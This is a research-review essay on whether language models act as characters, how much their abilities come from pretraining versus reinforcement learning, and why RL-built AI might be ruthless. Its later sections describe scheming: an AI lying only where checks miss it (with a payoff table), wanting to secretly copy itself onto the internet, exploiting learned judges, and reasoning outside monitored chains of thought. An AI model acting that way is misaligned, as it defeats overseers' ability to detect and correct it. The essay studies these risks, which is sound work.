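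An intermediate possibility is a simple mechanism that switches between characters. A model trained to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics could learn to play a liar. It could instead learn to play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know the answer, so no character lies, but the system still deceives its users. Someone who checked only whether the Assistant was honest would miss the deception.

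| View | The model's motives | In unfamiliar situations | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | Human-like, absorbed with the behaviour | Mostly what a person would do | Near what people have written |
| Predictor | Unknown, and not visible in its characters | Possibly nothing like a person | None set by the task |
| Simulator | None, though its characters have some | Whatever the likeliest character would do | The model's own power |
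| Persona selection | Those of the Assistant | What someone like the Assistant would do | Depends on what post-training adds |

### Looking inside the models

If post-training selects a character, the parts that make it up should already exist in the base model. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for these parts in OLMo-3-7B, a small open model whose developers published copies from many stages of its training. They had each copy write as an evil character and as a harmless one, and averaged the network's internal activity in each case. The difference between the two averages is called a persona vector. Adding it to the network's activity while the model writes should make the text more evil. They did the same for flattery, rudeness and humour.

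Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, since the method works only once a model can write coherently. The early vectors pointed in a rather different direction from the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. But they still changed the finished chatbot's behaviour in the expected way. Preference training, which teaches the model to favour some answers over others, did most to suppress the evil and flattering behaviour. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) made little further difference.

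Representations of emotion seem to follow the same pattern. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that simple classifiers could detect emotional content from the internal activity of base models as accurately as from that of fine-tuned ones. Post-training rearranged these representations but did not create them.

Both results count against the idea that post-training builds the Assistant from scratch. They do less to separate the other views, because an actress would also need some representation of evil to play a villain. Features left over from pretraining may also be easier to detect than new ones, a problem Marks and colleagues raise themselves. They also report that some features, often related to things like refusing requests, exist only in post-trained models, though one study put these at under 1% of the total.

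### What models pick up from stories

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested whether a chatbot takes on the traits of human characters it has only written about. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person gives another advice. In 100 of the stories, or 1.7%, the person asking for help becomes insulting, and the helper gives friendly but subtly harmful advice in response.

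The researchers then had ordinary conversations with the chatbot on subjects that weren't in the stories. It never gave harmful advice when the user stayed polite. When the user was rude, it did so 16% of the time, compared with 0.9% for a model trained only on harmless stories.

In another experiment, the characters all gave good help with spreadsheets, and only descriptions of their body language suggested whether they enjoyed it. The open model Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 66% of the time after training on characters who seemed to like spreadsheets, and 16% of the time after training on characters who seemed to dislike them. No character had stated a preference, so the model can't have been repeating their words. It had inferred a motive from their behaviour and acted on it, which is what Byrnes means when he says that human desires come along with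 the behaviour.

The chatbot didn't copy everyone equally. In some stories, helpful characters started talking about bees when told not to do something, while in others, dismissive characters talked about crows. When the chatbot was told not to do something, it talked about bees roughly 50% of the time and crows roughly 10%. When the researchers instructed it to be dismissive, it talked about crows more than bees. It also copied characters more when their mugs and sweatshirts were from elite universities (49.6%) than when the same characters had mugs and sweatshirts from less prestigious ones (21.7%).

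This fits the idea that a model has a detailed notion of what kind of person the Assistant is. But the researchers note that it may conflict with the persona selection account. The stories were about people, with no AIs in them, so on a strict reading they provided no evidence about the Assistant. The conflict goes away if the model learned something more general, such as that helpful individuals turn spiteful when insulted. In either case, 100 stories were enough to give the model a bad human-like motive.

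### Is there anything behind the character?

The hardest question for all these views is whether the network has goals that don't belong to the Assistant. One way to look for such goals is to remove the chat format, so that the network has no cue to speak as the Assistant. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", it continued with computer code instead of a poem, as if the sentence came from the middle of a file. A base model might well do the same. If the network were hiding its own goals behind the Assistant, they might show up in text like this, but the researchers generally see no sign of them.

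In another test, the researchers wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. They stopped the message just before the result and let the model continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, with heads and tails swapped in half of them, the model systematically favoured the task it preferred. The base model it came from typically gave heads and tails about 50% each.

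There is no reason for a pure predictor to predict that a fair coin will favour the Assistant. Post-training therefore changed more than the Assistant's own lines, which rules out the strictest version of the simulator view. The Assistant's preferences may affect everything the network writes, or the network may have acquired matching preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues don't think the test can show which explanation is right.

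The model favoured the same harmless tasks that the Assistant favours in ordinary conversations, and no alien preferences appeared. This is only weak evidence against an actress with unrelated goals, because an actress who hid her goals well enough would produce the same results.

Even apparently sinister behaviour can come from human stories. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in writing about AI takeover. Its training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips. The simulator and persona views easily explain the answer as the model completing a story about an AI with a secret, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a confession. But a system that acted out such a story with real tools could still do damage.

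None of these tests measures the limit of what prediction alone can do. AI systems have gone beyond human knowledge in mathematics, but they also had a great deal of reinforcement learning, so prediction alone may not explain their success. More reinforcement learning could also make the persona account less accurate. AlphaZero, for example, learned through reinforcement learning to pursue a goal with no human characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues hadn't noticed their account becoming worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when developers substantially scaled up post-training, but they think it could plausibly become much less useful if the scaling continues.

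## How much of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning?

If models got most of their abilities from reinforcement learning, the persona account might no longer describe them well. Byrnes argued in July 2026 that language models still get most of their abilities from imitative learning. He thinks RLVR matters too, but far less.

The balance between imitation and RL matters for alignment because Byrnes expects imitation to make models behave in human-like ways and RL to erode that behavior. It also affects what models will be good at. Imitation works best where people have written a great deal, and RLVR works best where software can check the result. Debugging meets both conditions, and language models are very good at it.

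### Counting bits of selection

Byrnes compares the stages of training by how much each one raises the chance that a model succeeds at a task. Every doubling of the chance counts as one bit:

bits of selection = log₂(chance afterwards ÷ chance before)

Suppose a network with random weights has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of completing a task, pretraining raises this to 0.1%, and RL raises it to 90%. Pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁹⁷, which is about 322 bits, and RL multiplies it by 900, which is about 10 bits. By this count, imitation during pretraining accounts for 97% of the improvement.

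In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes had used a similar invented example, in which the random network had a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing a difficult mathematical proof.

| Stage | Chance of success afterwards | Bits of selection | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 | 95% |
| RLHF or a similar method | 1% | 3.3 | 2% |
| RLVR | 30% | 4.9 | 3% |

He gave this example to support his claim that imitation explains 99% of a language model's skilful behaviour, but the example's numbers give only 95%. For pretraining to account for 99%, the random network's chance would have to be about 10⁻²⁴⁸.

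That starting chance depends mostly on the length of the answer. If a random network picks from 100,000 possible tokens, its chance of writing one particular ten-token answer is 10⁻⁵⁰, and its chance of writing a particular fifty-token answer is 10⁻²⁵⁰. If the later success rates stay the same, asking for the longer answer raises pretraining's share from 95% to 99%, even though the model has learned nothing different. The share is large on any reasonable assumptions, but the exact percentage means very little.

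The count also gives every bit the same weight. A model that succeeds once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts and one that succeeds once in 10²⁰ are equally useless, yet 266 bits separate them. The last 10 bits turn a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts into one that succeeds nine times in ten. Byrnes accepts that this is a huge practical difference. His calculation is about where a model's knowledge comes from, and a small amount of later training could still determine what the model does with that knowledge.

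### Can a base model do it with enough attempts?

Byrnes's example assumes that a model already succeeds occasionally before RL. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct, a measure called pass@k. They compared open models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they mostly used Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion weights.

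With one attempt at each problem, the RL-trained models did better than their base models, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. Another RL-trained model was nearly 30% ahead of its base model with one attempt but fell behind with more attempts.

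To see how this can happen, suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving problem A and a 1% chance of solving problem B. RL raises the first chance to 90% but lowers the second to zero, because the model has stopped trying the approach that occasionally worked. With one attempt at each problem, RL raises the average success rate from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each, the average chance of solving a problem at least once is 96% for the base model and only 50% for the RL-trained model.

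A model can also guess the answer to a mathematics problem, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the base model used valid reasoning at least once for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the RL-trained model did so for 23 of 25. On harder competition problems, the base model did so for 5 of 6 and the RL-trained model for 4 of 6. Guessing therefore explains little of the result.

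Yue and colleagues also studied distillation, in which a model learns by imitating the reasoning of a stronger one. Unlike RLVR, distillation let models solve problems they couldn't solve before. This fits Byrnes's view that models gain new knowledge through imitation.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. Karan and Du (2025) got base models to perform about as well as RL-trained ones without further training. Their algorithm samples repeatedly and uses the base model's own probabilities to decide which versions of an answer to keep. In another experiment that Byrnes cites, researchers randomly changed the weights of a model that had not gone through RLVR and had the altered copies vote on each answer. The results were again comparable to RLVR's.

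Venhoff and colleagues instead looked inside the models and concluded that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning methods it already has, while distillation installs new ones. This is Byrnes's default view of RL. On this view, a base model has learned from human text that it can press on, go back, question an assumption or try a different strategy, and RL teaches it which of these to do next. That choice matters a lot in a long chain of thought, where one bad step can waste everything that follows.

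Liu and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL*, that RL can discover problem-solving methods entirely absent from the base model. They trained a small model (1.5 billion weights) with RL for an unusually long time. The trained model succeeded every time on many tasks that the base model never solved, however many attempts it made.

Byrnes thinks this may be true but that they haven't proved it. Their graphs stop at 256 attempts, and a base model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would have a 97% chance of failing all 256. A long task could also hide abilities that the base model has. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps and the base model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of solving the whole problem is 10⁻²⁰. If RL raises the chance for each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time. Byrnes wouldn't call this a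 new way of solving it, because the base model could already do every step.

In this example, though, RL supplies 65 bits of selection instead of 10. Byrnes replies that a random network would have an even smaller chance of writing such a long answer, so pretraining still gets most of the credit. But nobody could make 10²⁰ attempts, so anyone assessing whether a model is dangerous would find an ability that shows up once in 10²⁰ attempts missing before RL and present afterwards.

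Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even a program choosing tokens at random would write a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. So whether RL "creates" or "uncovers" an ability depends on how many attempts one allows. Their result is interesting because the base models needed only 128 to 1,024 attempts.

All these experiments used open models that leading models have since overtaken, and companies now do much more RL. Byrnes himself warns against relying too heavily on the experiments. They are good evidence that early RLVR mostly made existing abilities more reliable, but today's leading models may have learned much more from it.

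### How much can a model learn from a reward?

Byrnes also argues that a reward carries little information. In pretraining, the network learns something from every token, up to 16.6 bits if there are 100,000 possible tokens. In the simplest form of RLVR, a whole attempt gets a pass or a fail, which is at most one bit. If the attempt is 100,000 tokens long, pretraining can supply 1.7 million times as much information per token.

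In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord similarly estimates that RL offers about a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining. He cautions that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn.

A pass-or-fail result provides a full bit of information only when passing and failing are equally likely. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, each result provides about 0.011 bits on average, because failure was nearly certain. RL therefore gets very little information from each attempt when the model can hardly do the task.

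If developers split their compute equally between pretraining and RL, RL would provide about 0.0001% of the information by Ord's ratio. Byrnes allows for 0.01%. The companies don't publish the real split. Byrnes cites a guess that RLVR takes 20% of training compute, but says it could be over half for all he knows.

He infers that RL accounts for a similarly tiny share of the changes to the network's weights, unless the step sizes are very different. A reader objected that RL raises the probability of every token in a successful attempt, so the weights might move about as much as they would if the model were pretraining on the same text. Researchers comparing models before and after RL generally find small changes, and on ordinary text the model's predictions stay close to the base model's. But in a large network, a small change to the weights can change behaviour a lot.

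RL can take a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred or a few thousand training steps, and sometimes brings strong gains in ten. Judged only by how much information it gives the model, RL should hardly work, and Millidge tries to explain why it does in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). The attempts don't seem to contain special information, since training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than RL, even though imitation gives it something to learn from at every token.

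Millidge answers that the few bits RL supplies are all about whether the model succeeds at the task. Most of what a model learns in pretraining helps it predict words that have nothing to do with the task. If only one in a million bits from pretraining is relevant to success, the two methods supply equal amounts of useful information for the same compute.

Millidge agrees that RL can't supply enough bits to teach a model something like language from scratch. Earlier RL systems needed millions of hours of play to learn simple Atari games that people pick up in minutes, because people already know how to see and act. Before starting RL, companies now often put a model through "mid-training", in which it imitates examples similar to the tasks it will face. Some of its attempts then succeed as soon as RL starts, and RL only has to change the model a little. Byrnes recommends this account and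 sees no conflict with his own.

Another reader asked why companies would use a fifth of their compute for RL if it contributed so little. One answer is that companies allocate compute based on how much they expect additional compute to help, not how much each method has contributed so far. Pretraining already gets so much compute that further increases bring small gains. By one commenter's figures, ten times as much pretraining compute would remove only about 11% of the loss that training can still reduce.

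Byrnes adds that companies would prefer to get the same improvement by imitation, which would be much cheaper. They do this whenever another model already has the ability and they can train on its reasoning. But a developer can't overtake the best existing model by copying it, so it has to use RL. This seems right, and it means RL may account for much of the newest models' improvement over the previous ones, even if most of the abilities they share come from imitation.

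Copying between models also makes RL's contribution harder to measure. If one company's model learns to reason through RL and another company trains a model to imitate that reasoning, Byrnes counts the second model's gains as coming from RL. This is sensible, because the abilities didn't come from human writing. But outsiders can't tell how much of a model's "imitative" training used text generated by RL-trained models, so RL could indirectly account for a much larger share of the model's ability than of its training steps.

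### Could a few bits be enough to change a model's goals?

The amount of information may be the wrong thing to measure for alignment. A reader of Byrnes's July post pointed out that a model needs a vast number of bits to store facts that have almost nothing to do with alignment, such as which pastry a bakery is known for. Goals and ways of reasoning matter far more and might take up very little space. The reader noted that a complete RL program fits into 500 lines of code.

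The insecure program in the previous section shows how few bits it might take. One training example raised the model's probability that the Assistant was malicious from 2% to 91%. By Byrnes's measure, that is about 5.5 bits, or roughly half of what he credits to RL in his July example.

Byrnes replied that pretraining supplies goals as well as facts. A base model might continue "I'm cold" with a sentence about putting on a coat. Once the model can use tools, continuations like this become actions in pursuit of a goal that still comes from human text. But he agreed that he can't work out from first principles how quickly RL dilutes a model's niceness. So even if imitation provides 95% or 99% of the bits, it doesn't follow that the same share of a model's motives is human-like.

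### What readable reasoning shows

Byrnes also sees evidence in models' chains of thought that RL has had much less influence than imitation. In RLVR, the reward generally depends on the final result, so the model isn't rewarded for keeping its reasoning readable. If RL had thoroughly reshaped a model, he would expect its reasoning to drift towards what looks to us like random tokens from many languages. Real chains of thought can be strange, but people can still mostly read them.

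Rohin Shah of DeepMind makes the same connection in the other direction, arguing that because models get their abilities mostly from imitation, their reasoning will stay readable for some time. Both inferences are reasonable, but using each to support the other would be circular.

One objection is that a model can think in new ways and still write in ordinary language. Mathematicians and chess players often have insights they can't put into words at first, and then record them in familiar terms. A chain of thought could also stay readable while leaving out most of the work or misdescribing how the model reached its answer. Another reader suggested that human language might be an efficient way to reason about a wide range of subjects, in which case RL would be unlikely to replace it.

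Byrnes accepts that RL can give a model some new ways of thinking without making its reasoning unreadable, but he thinks a complete transformation would be noticeable in that reasoning. He compares a teenager in her first number theory class with herself many years later, after she has mastered a very advanced field. Her later notes would baffle the teenager, even the parts in words. He thinks RLVR hasn't changed models nearly that much.

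In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A model's written reasoning might therefore be in plain English but leave out much of its thinking. Wang and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. The existence of this ability weakens Byrnes's argument from readability, but its link to pretraining supports his conclusion, since it suggests that pretraining is still responsible for important gains in ability.

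### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Byrnes expects imitation to keep language models fairly close to what people already know. New mathematics is a demanding test of this, because software can verify a proof that nobody yet understands.

On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results from a model it hadn't made public. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

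One of them was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles made of many rules, each linking two unknowns so that the value of either one fixes the value of the other. In some puzzles, 99% of the rules can hold at once, and in others at most 1% can. The conjecture is that if the unknowns can take enough different values, no efficient algorithm can reliably tell the two kinds apart, unless every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. It implies that many practical optimization problems are hard even to approximate well.

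*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first impressions of Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent much of her career on the conjecture. She said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", which is a recursive way of encoding information. She called it "some alien craziness" and still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code.

In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation on its quantum bits if it could consult a suitable classical function. The release also included the model's proof that it could, though most experts had expected the opposite. Another result gives a faster way to multiply matrices, using a completely different approach from the previous record. These results are hard to explain if models only repeat what most experts would say.

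The AI went further on Unique Games than human experts had, but they weren't far behind. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of MIT had worked on related problems for seven years. With two doctoral students, he had recently proved a weaker relative of the conjecture, also using a newly constructed code. When they heard that OpenAI might have a proof, they rushed out a 95-page draft on 14 September. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes their result as a milestone.

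It can also be hard to tell whether a model has used unpublished human work. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the problem with the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, and had put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool. Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that OpenAI told Buckmaster the model hadn't looked up user data, but didn't answer when he asked whether it had trained on his and Alpöge's sessions. Because it may have trained on them, the solution is weak evidence about what a model can do without human ideas.

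On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies precise limits on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein ran four machine checks on it and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

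In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks the proof is too long and rough to tell yet whether it contains ideas that will help elsewhere. Alpöge's account sounds more like a new connection. He says the argument descends from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler version of the problem. Alpöge had the idea of combining two lines of thought from an easier setting and found the right place to apply them. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him, with suggestions that he expects will astonish other mathematicians.

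The AI supplied more of the central ideas for the minimum spanning tree algorithm. The problem is to connect every point in a network using links with the smallest total length. Researchers had spent decades looking for a method that uses no randomness and always takes time proportional to the network's size. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one on 23 November. They wrote that an OpenAI model had generated the main ideas entirely, and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them.

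Together, these results show that AI systems built on language models can have important ideas that nobody has had before. They don't show whether models trained only by imitation can. OpenAI's announcement gives no details of how it trained its model, so outsiders can't tell how much imitation and RL each contributed.

They are also compatible with RL having changed the model fairly little. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the proof about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9%, it succeeds 37% of the time. RL would have supplied only 13 bits, but the model would go from almost never proving the theorem to often proving it. This explanation works best for long proofs made of familiar steps. It is less convincing for the new code in the Unique Games proof, unless inventing such a code also breaks down into steps that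 a base model could sometimes take.

Byrnes had anticipated part of this in July, before most of these results. He said, thinking mainly of an earlier AI result on the unit distance conjecture, that mathematicians could understand AI-made proofs fairly quickly with concepts they already had, much as you can learn a stranger's name without learning a new language. He contrasted this with the two centuries mathematicians spent building modern number theory, and with AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of human progress in chess and Go within 72 hours of training. He thinks RLVR on language models has done nothing comparable.

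The Unique Games proof is some evidence against this. Moshkovitz found it impossible to read without help from AI, and Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by any human. But they were writing within a day or so of the release, and Moshkovitz blamed terrible writing as well as unfamiliar ideas. The Riemann proof may be easier to understand. Within two days of its release, Rubinstein had used several AI models to help him draft a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory, though he still took thirteen steps on trust. If specialists can follow the new proofs after a few months' work, the ideas are still fairly close to human mathematics, but Byrnes's ceiling will look much less plausible if they need years to learn new concepts first.

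Mathematics has both centuries of human writing and checkable results, so we would expect language models to do best there. Byrnes says he has seen no demonstration that checkable rewards are enough on their own in a field far from anything people have thought about.

Yudkowsky expects the methods to work on a much wider range of tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that they should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Williams suggests that this ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Some parts of AI research are easier to test than others. A developer can measure whether a new training method lowers the loss, but will find it much harder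 to test whether a research direction is worth a year's work, or whether a more capable model still has the goals its makers intended.

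## Why might an AI built by reinforcement learning be ruthless?

Byrnes expects a superintelligence to lie, cheat and steal whenever doing so serves its goals, and not to care whether anyone lives or dies, including the people who built it. He agrees that today's language models aren't like this. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that their good behaviour tells us little, because a superintelligence would get its abilities in a different way. His argument has five steps:

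1. An AI that can found a company and run it for years, or invent a new science, isn't acting at random. Something explains why its actions work.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI imitates skilled people, or it is a consequentialist that searches for actions leading to the outcomes it wants.
3. Imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know, so a superintelligence would have to rely on search.
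4. Search finds whatever means best achieve the objective, including harmful ones.
5. A superintelligence will therefore be ruthless unless its objective rules that out, and nobody yet knows how to write such an objective.

Byrnes wouldn't call someone who is kind to friends and cruel to enemies "ruthless", because they do care about some people. An AI could therefore be less bad than he predicts and still be very dangerous. He doesn't object to ruthless search in an AI that only plays chess or designs chips.

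### Are there only two explanations?

Skilful behaviour needs an explanation, but there may be more than two possible explanations. Byrnes concedes that conventional programming can also do impressive things, though he doesn't think it could produce superintelligence. When a reader asked how he had ruled out everything else, he answered that if another approach looked promising, many people would be working on it and he would have heard. This is a weak reason to think that no third method exists, especially since Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from an algorithm that nobody has invented yet.

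Readers suggested alternatives, such as a language model that thinks about a problem for a long time and then trains on its own best conclusions, or a large conventional program, written by programmers, that calls on language models for individual steps. Byrnes replies with his objections to the sealed box, that errors would build up in the first system and that the second would rely too much on context windows. These are reasons to think the systems would be too weak, not ruthless. He even says it might be good news if the first one worked. His claim that there are only two explanations therefore depends heavily on his views about what language models can't do.

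Another reader pointed out that people learn a lot from being surprised, which is neither imitation nor the pursuit of a goal. Byrnes could accept this without changing his argument much, because surprise explains how people learn things, not how they decide what to do with that knowledge.

A more serious problem for this argument is that an AI could combine imitation and search. It might absorb human goals, including concern for others, from human text and then search for ways to achieve them. It would succeed because of the search, even though its goals came from people.

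### Does search make an AI ruthless?

Byrnes's main evidence is that RL systems in the 2010s pursued whatever their reward function specified. For example, a program called PlayFun learned to pause Tetris forever so that it would never lose. He notes in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that a program like AlphaZero would become superhuman at losing if its programmers swapped the rewards for winning and losing.

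He thinks a powerful search also turns mild aims into extreme ones. For example, "It's good if the human is happy" becomes an aim to make the human's happiness as certain as possible, which the AI could pursue by forcibly drugging the human.

One reader objected that a planning AI chooses the plan its own internal evaluation rates highest, rather than directly maximizing anything in the world, and that this evaluation could depend on learned concepts such as loyalty or keeping promises. The reader acknowledged that a thorough search might find plans the AI wrongly rates as loyal. But an AI that kept misjudging plans in this way would also fail at practical tasks, so developers may have to solve part of the problem just to make it useful.

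In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that an AI wouldn't pick up kindness from living among people. He imagines seeing a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns that queueing leads to ice cream, and perhaps what Ahmed wants and feels, but this doesn't make the observer want to queue unless they already like ice cream. Similarly, a soldier can understand an enemy's feelings and use that knowledge to kill him. Most people who saw Ahmed would also feel some pull to fit in or sympathise with him, but Byrnes thinks this comes from innate drives that an AI wouldn't have by default.

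Search and planning don't have to make an agent ruthless, since people do both and most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes agrees, and imagines an elderly woman alone with her dying daughter during a blizzard, when nobody will ever know how she behaves. He predicts that more than 90% of people in her position would comfort the daughter. He thinks they would do so because evolution gave people social instincts, and that AI developers would have to build in something similar on purpose. Whether search makes an AI ruthless therefore depends on what the reward function trains it to want.

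### Why is the reward hard to write?

Byrnes writes that a 300-page textbook on RL will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximize it. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight simple checks to reward functions from self-driving car papers in leading journals and conferences, and found flaws in nearly all of them.

A program rewards what its code specifies, even if the programmer meant something else. People often used to explain the alignment problem with stories about genies who grant wishes too literally, but these stories went out of fashion once chatbots could understand ordinary requests. Byrnes thinks the problem of literalness will return with brain-like AGI, whose desires would come from a reward function written in code rather than from human text.

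People also confuse what they want with how they expect to get it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix the two. For example, someone who wants to be healthy might reward an assistant for every gym session it books. A weak assistant would book a few, while a powerful one might fill the person's whole week.

One response is to have the AI infer the reward its designer intended from the one the designer wrote, which may be mistaken. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on this method. It lets the AI tell when to trust the written reward, which can prevent some harmful side effects. But the developers would still have to make the AI care about the intended reward, and Byrnes doesn't know how to give brain-like AGI a goal that complicated.

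### "Don't lie" and "don't get caught"

Even a designer who knew exactly what to reward would have trouble detecting it. Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what the AI visibly does and what happens in the world. Nearly all reward functions in use are behaviorist. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that a penalty for lying is in effect a penalty for getting caught lying, because the reward function can't penalise a lie that goes undetected.

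Suppose an AI gains 1 point from each lie and loses 10 if the checks detect it. The checks detect lies in 80% of situations, and the AI can tell which situations those are.

| What the AI does | Average score per situation |
|---|---|
| Always lies | −7.0 |
| Never lies | 0 |
| Lies only where the checks will miss it | +0.2 |

Training favours the selective liar. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points wouldn't help, because the selective liar never incurs it. Checks that detected lies in 99% of situations would reduce its advantage to 0.01 points but wouldn't remove it.

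Byrnes expects small evasions to grow into a general liking for breaking rules without getting caught. At the extreme, he imagines an AI in a laboratory that would love to secretly copy itself onto the internet to gather money and power. The copy would help with almost any goal. It could buy more computing power for an AI that wanted to win video games, or pay people to run experiments for one that wanted to write a great scientific paper. The argument therefore doesn't require an AI that wants reward for its own sake.

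Developers can set traps, such as a fake chance to escape, and penalise the AI if it takes one. Byrnes recommends this as a check but doesn't expect it to change what the AI wants. He compares the AI to a prisoner who has repeatedly been caught and punished for trying to escape. If a riot later leaves the gates open and the guards dead, the prisoner will still leave, because the punishments taught him which escapes would fail but didn't make him enjoy prison. The AI is also unlikely to settle on a blanket rule against lying just because such a rule is simpler. RL systems already learn rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.

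Rohin Shah objected that Byrnes assumes the misbehaving AI is perfect but its overseers make mistakes. The overseers only need to be good enough that the AI can't systematically exploit them. The example supports Shah on this point. If the AI sometimes misjudges which lies the checks will miss, selective lying no longer scores better than honesty once the AI is wrong more than one time in ten. With a penalty of 100 points, that threshold drops to one time in a hundred. Strong checks and heavy penalties can therefore make honesty the best policy for an AI that can't predict the checks very well. They become less effective as the AI gets better at predicting the checks, unless the checks improve too.

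Shah also pointed out that training rewards an AI for what happens within a limited period. Seizing power would increase the AI's reward only if it produced results before that period ended, and for now the periods are short. Byrnes replied that people make plans much longer than anything they have experienced, and gave the example of his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan. Another reader expected the periods to grow to a year or more as companies train AI for longer projects.

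Byrnes conceded some of this and revised his post. He still maintains that the AI would want to escape if it were certain to succeed, which is a weaker claim than saying it would ever get the chance. Shah thought Byrnes's reasons showed that this kind of scheming might happen, but not that it must. That seems right, since the outcome depends on how well the overseers keep up with the AI.

### Weak and strong optimization

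Developers could replace the handwritten reward with a learned judge, as RLHF does with its reward model. But the harder an AI searches for a high score, the more likely it is to find the judge's mistakes.

When a judge scores many plans, the one with the highest score is usually overrated, an effect statisticians call the optimizer's curse. If the plans are all equally good but the scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the top plan out of 10 will typically be overrated by about 1.5 points. The top plan out of 1,000 will be overrated by about 3.2 points, and the top plan out of a million by about 4.9. A real judge may do worse, because its errors tend to be largest for plans unlike anything in its training.

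RLHF mostly avoids this because it doesn't search very hard for ways to get reward. Its drift penalty keeps the model close to its pretrained behaviour. Without the penalty, the model would end up repeating words endlessly, which would make it useless but not dangerous, so developers have a strong reason to keep the penalty.

Byrnes thinks the same limit on training, which keeps a chatbot clever, would keep a pure RL agent such as brain-like AGI from becoming capable. Such an agent has no human behaviour to stay close to and must learn everything from its rewards, so gentle training would leave it "writhing around". Strong training would make it capable, but would also let it find the judge's mistakes and make clever plans to exploit them.

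A second protection is that RLHF usually rewards a model for a single reply, so the model gets no reward for a scheme that succeeds next year. Google DeepMind has proposed MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), which would preserve this limit. It would reward the AI for an action based on whether people judge it a good step, not on its later results. Byrnes doubts that an AI trained this way could become capable enough.

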